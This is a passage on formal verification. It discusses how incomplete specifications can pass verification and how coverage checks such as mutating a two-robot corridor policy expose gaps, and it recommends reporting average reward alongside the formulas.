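The objection also holds that a set of formulas is never complete. Ball and Kupferman agree that completeness depends entirely on the people who write the specification, and add that the designer has probably also overlooked any behaviour missing from it. Passing verification is weak evidence of a specification's quality. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 program specifications that had passed verification and classed 25.7% as having no content. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes errors in the specifications of code that engineers had already verified.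 Vacuity checks exposed some of these errors.

Evaluators can look for gaps by changing the system slightly and checking whether any formula stops holding. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, develop several versions of this method and warn that no single measure is absolute. It is easy to try on the corridor's alternating policy, P1, with its three formulas:

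- If both robots enter together once, conflict avoidance fails.
- If A takes all of B's turns, bounded waiting fails.
- If the corridor stays empty at every third step, all three formulas still hold, because each robot still enters within two steps of starting to wait.

The last change lowers the return from 12 to 8, which is immediately visible in the average reward. This is a good reason to keep reporting the average alongside the formulas.
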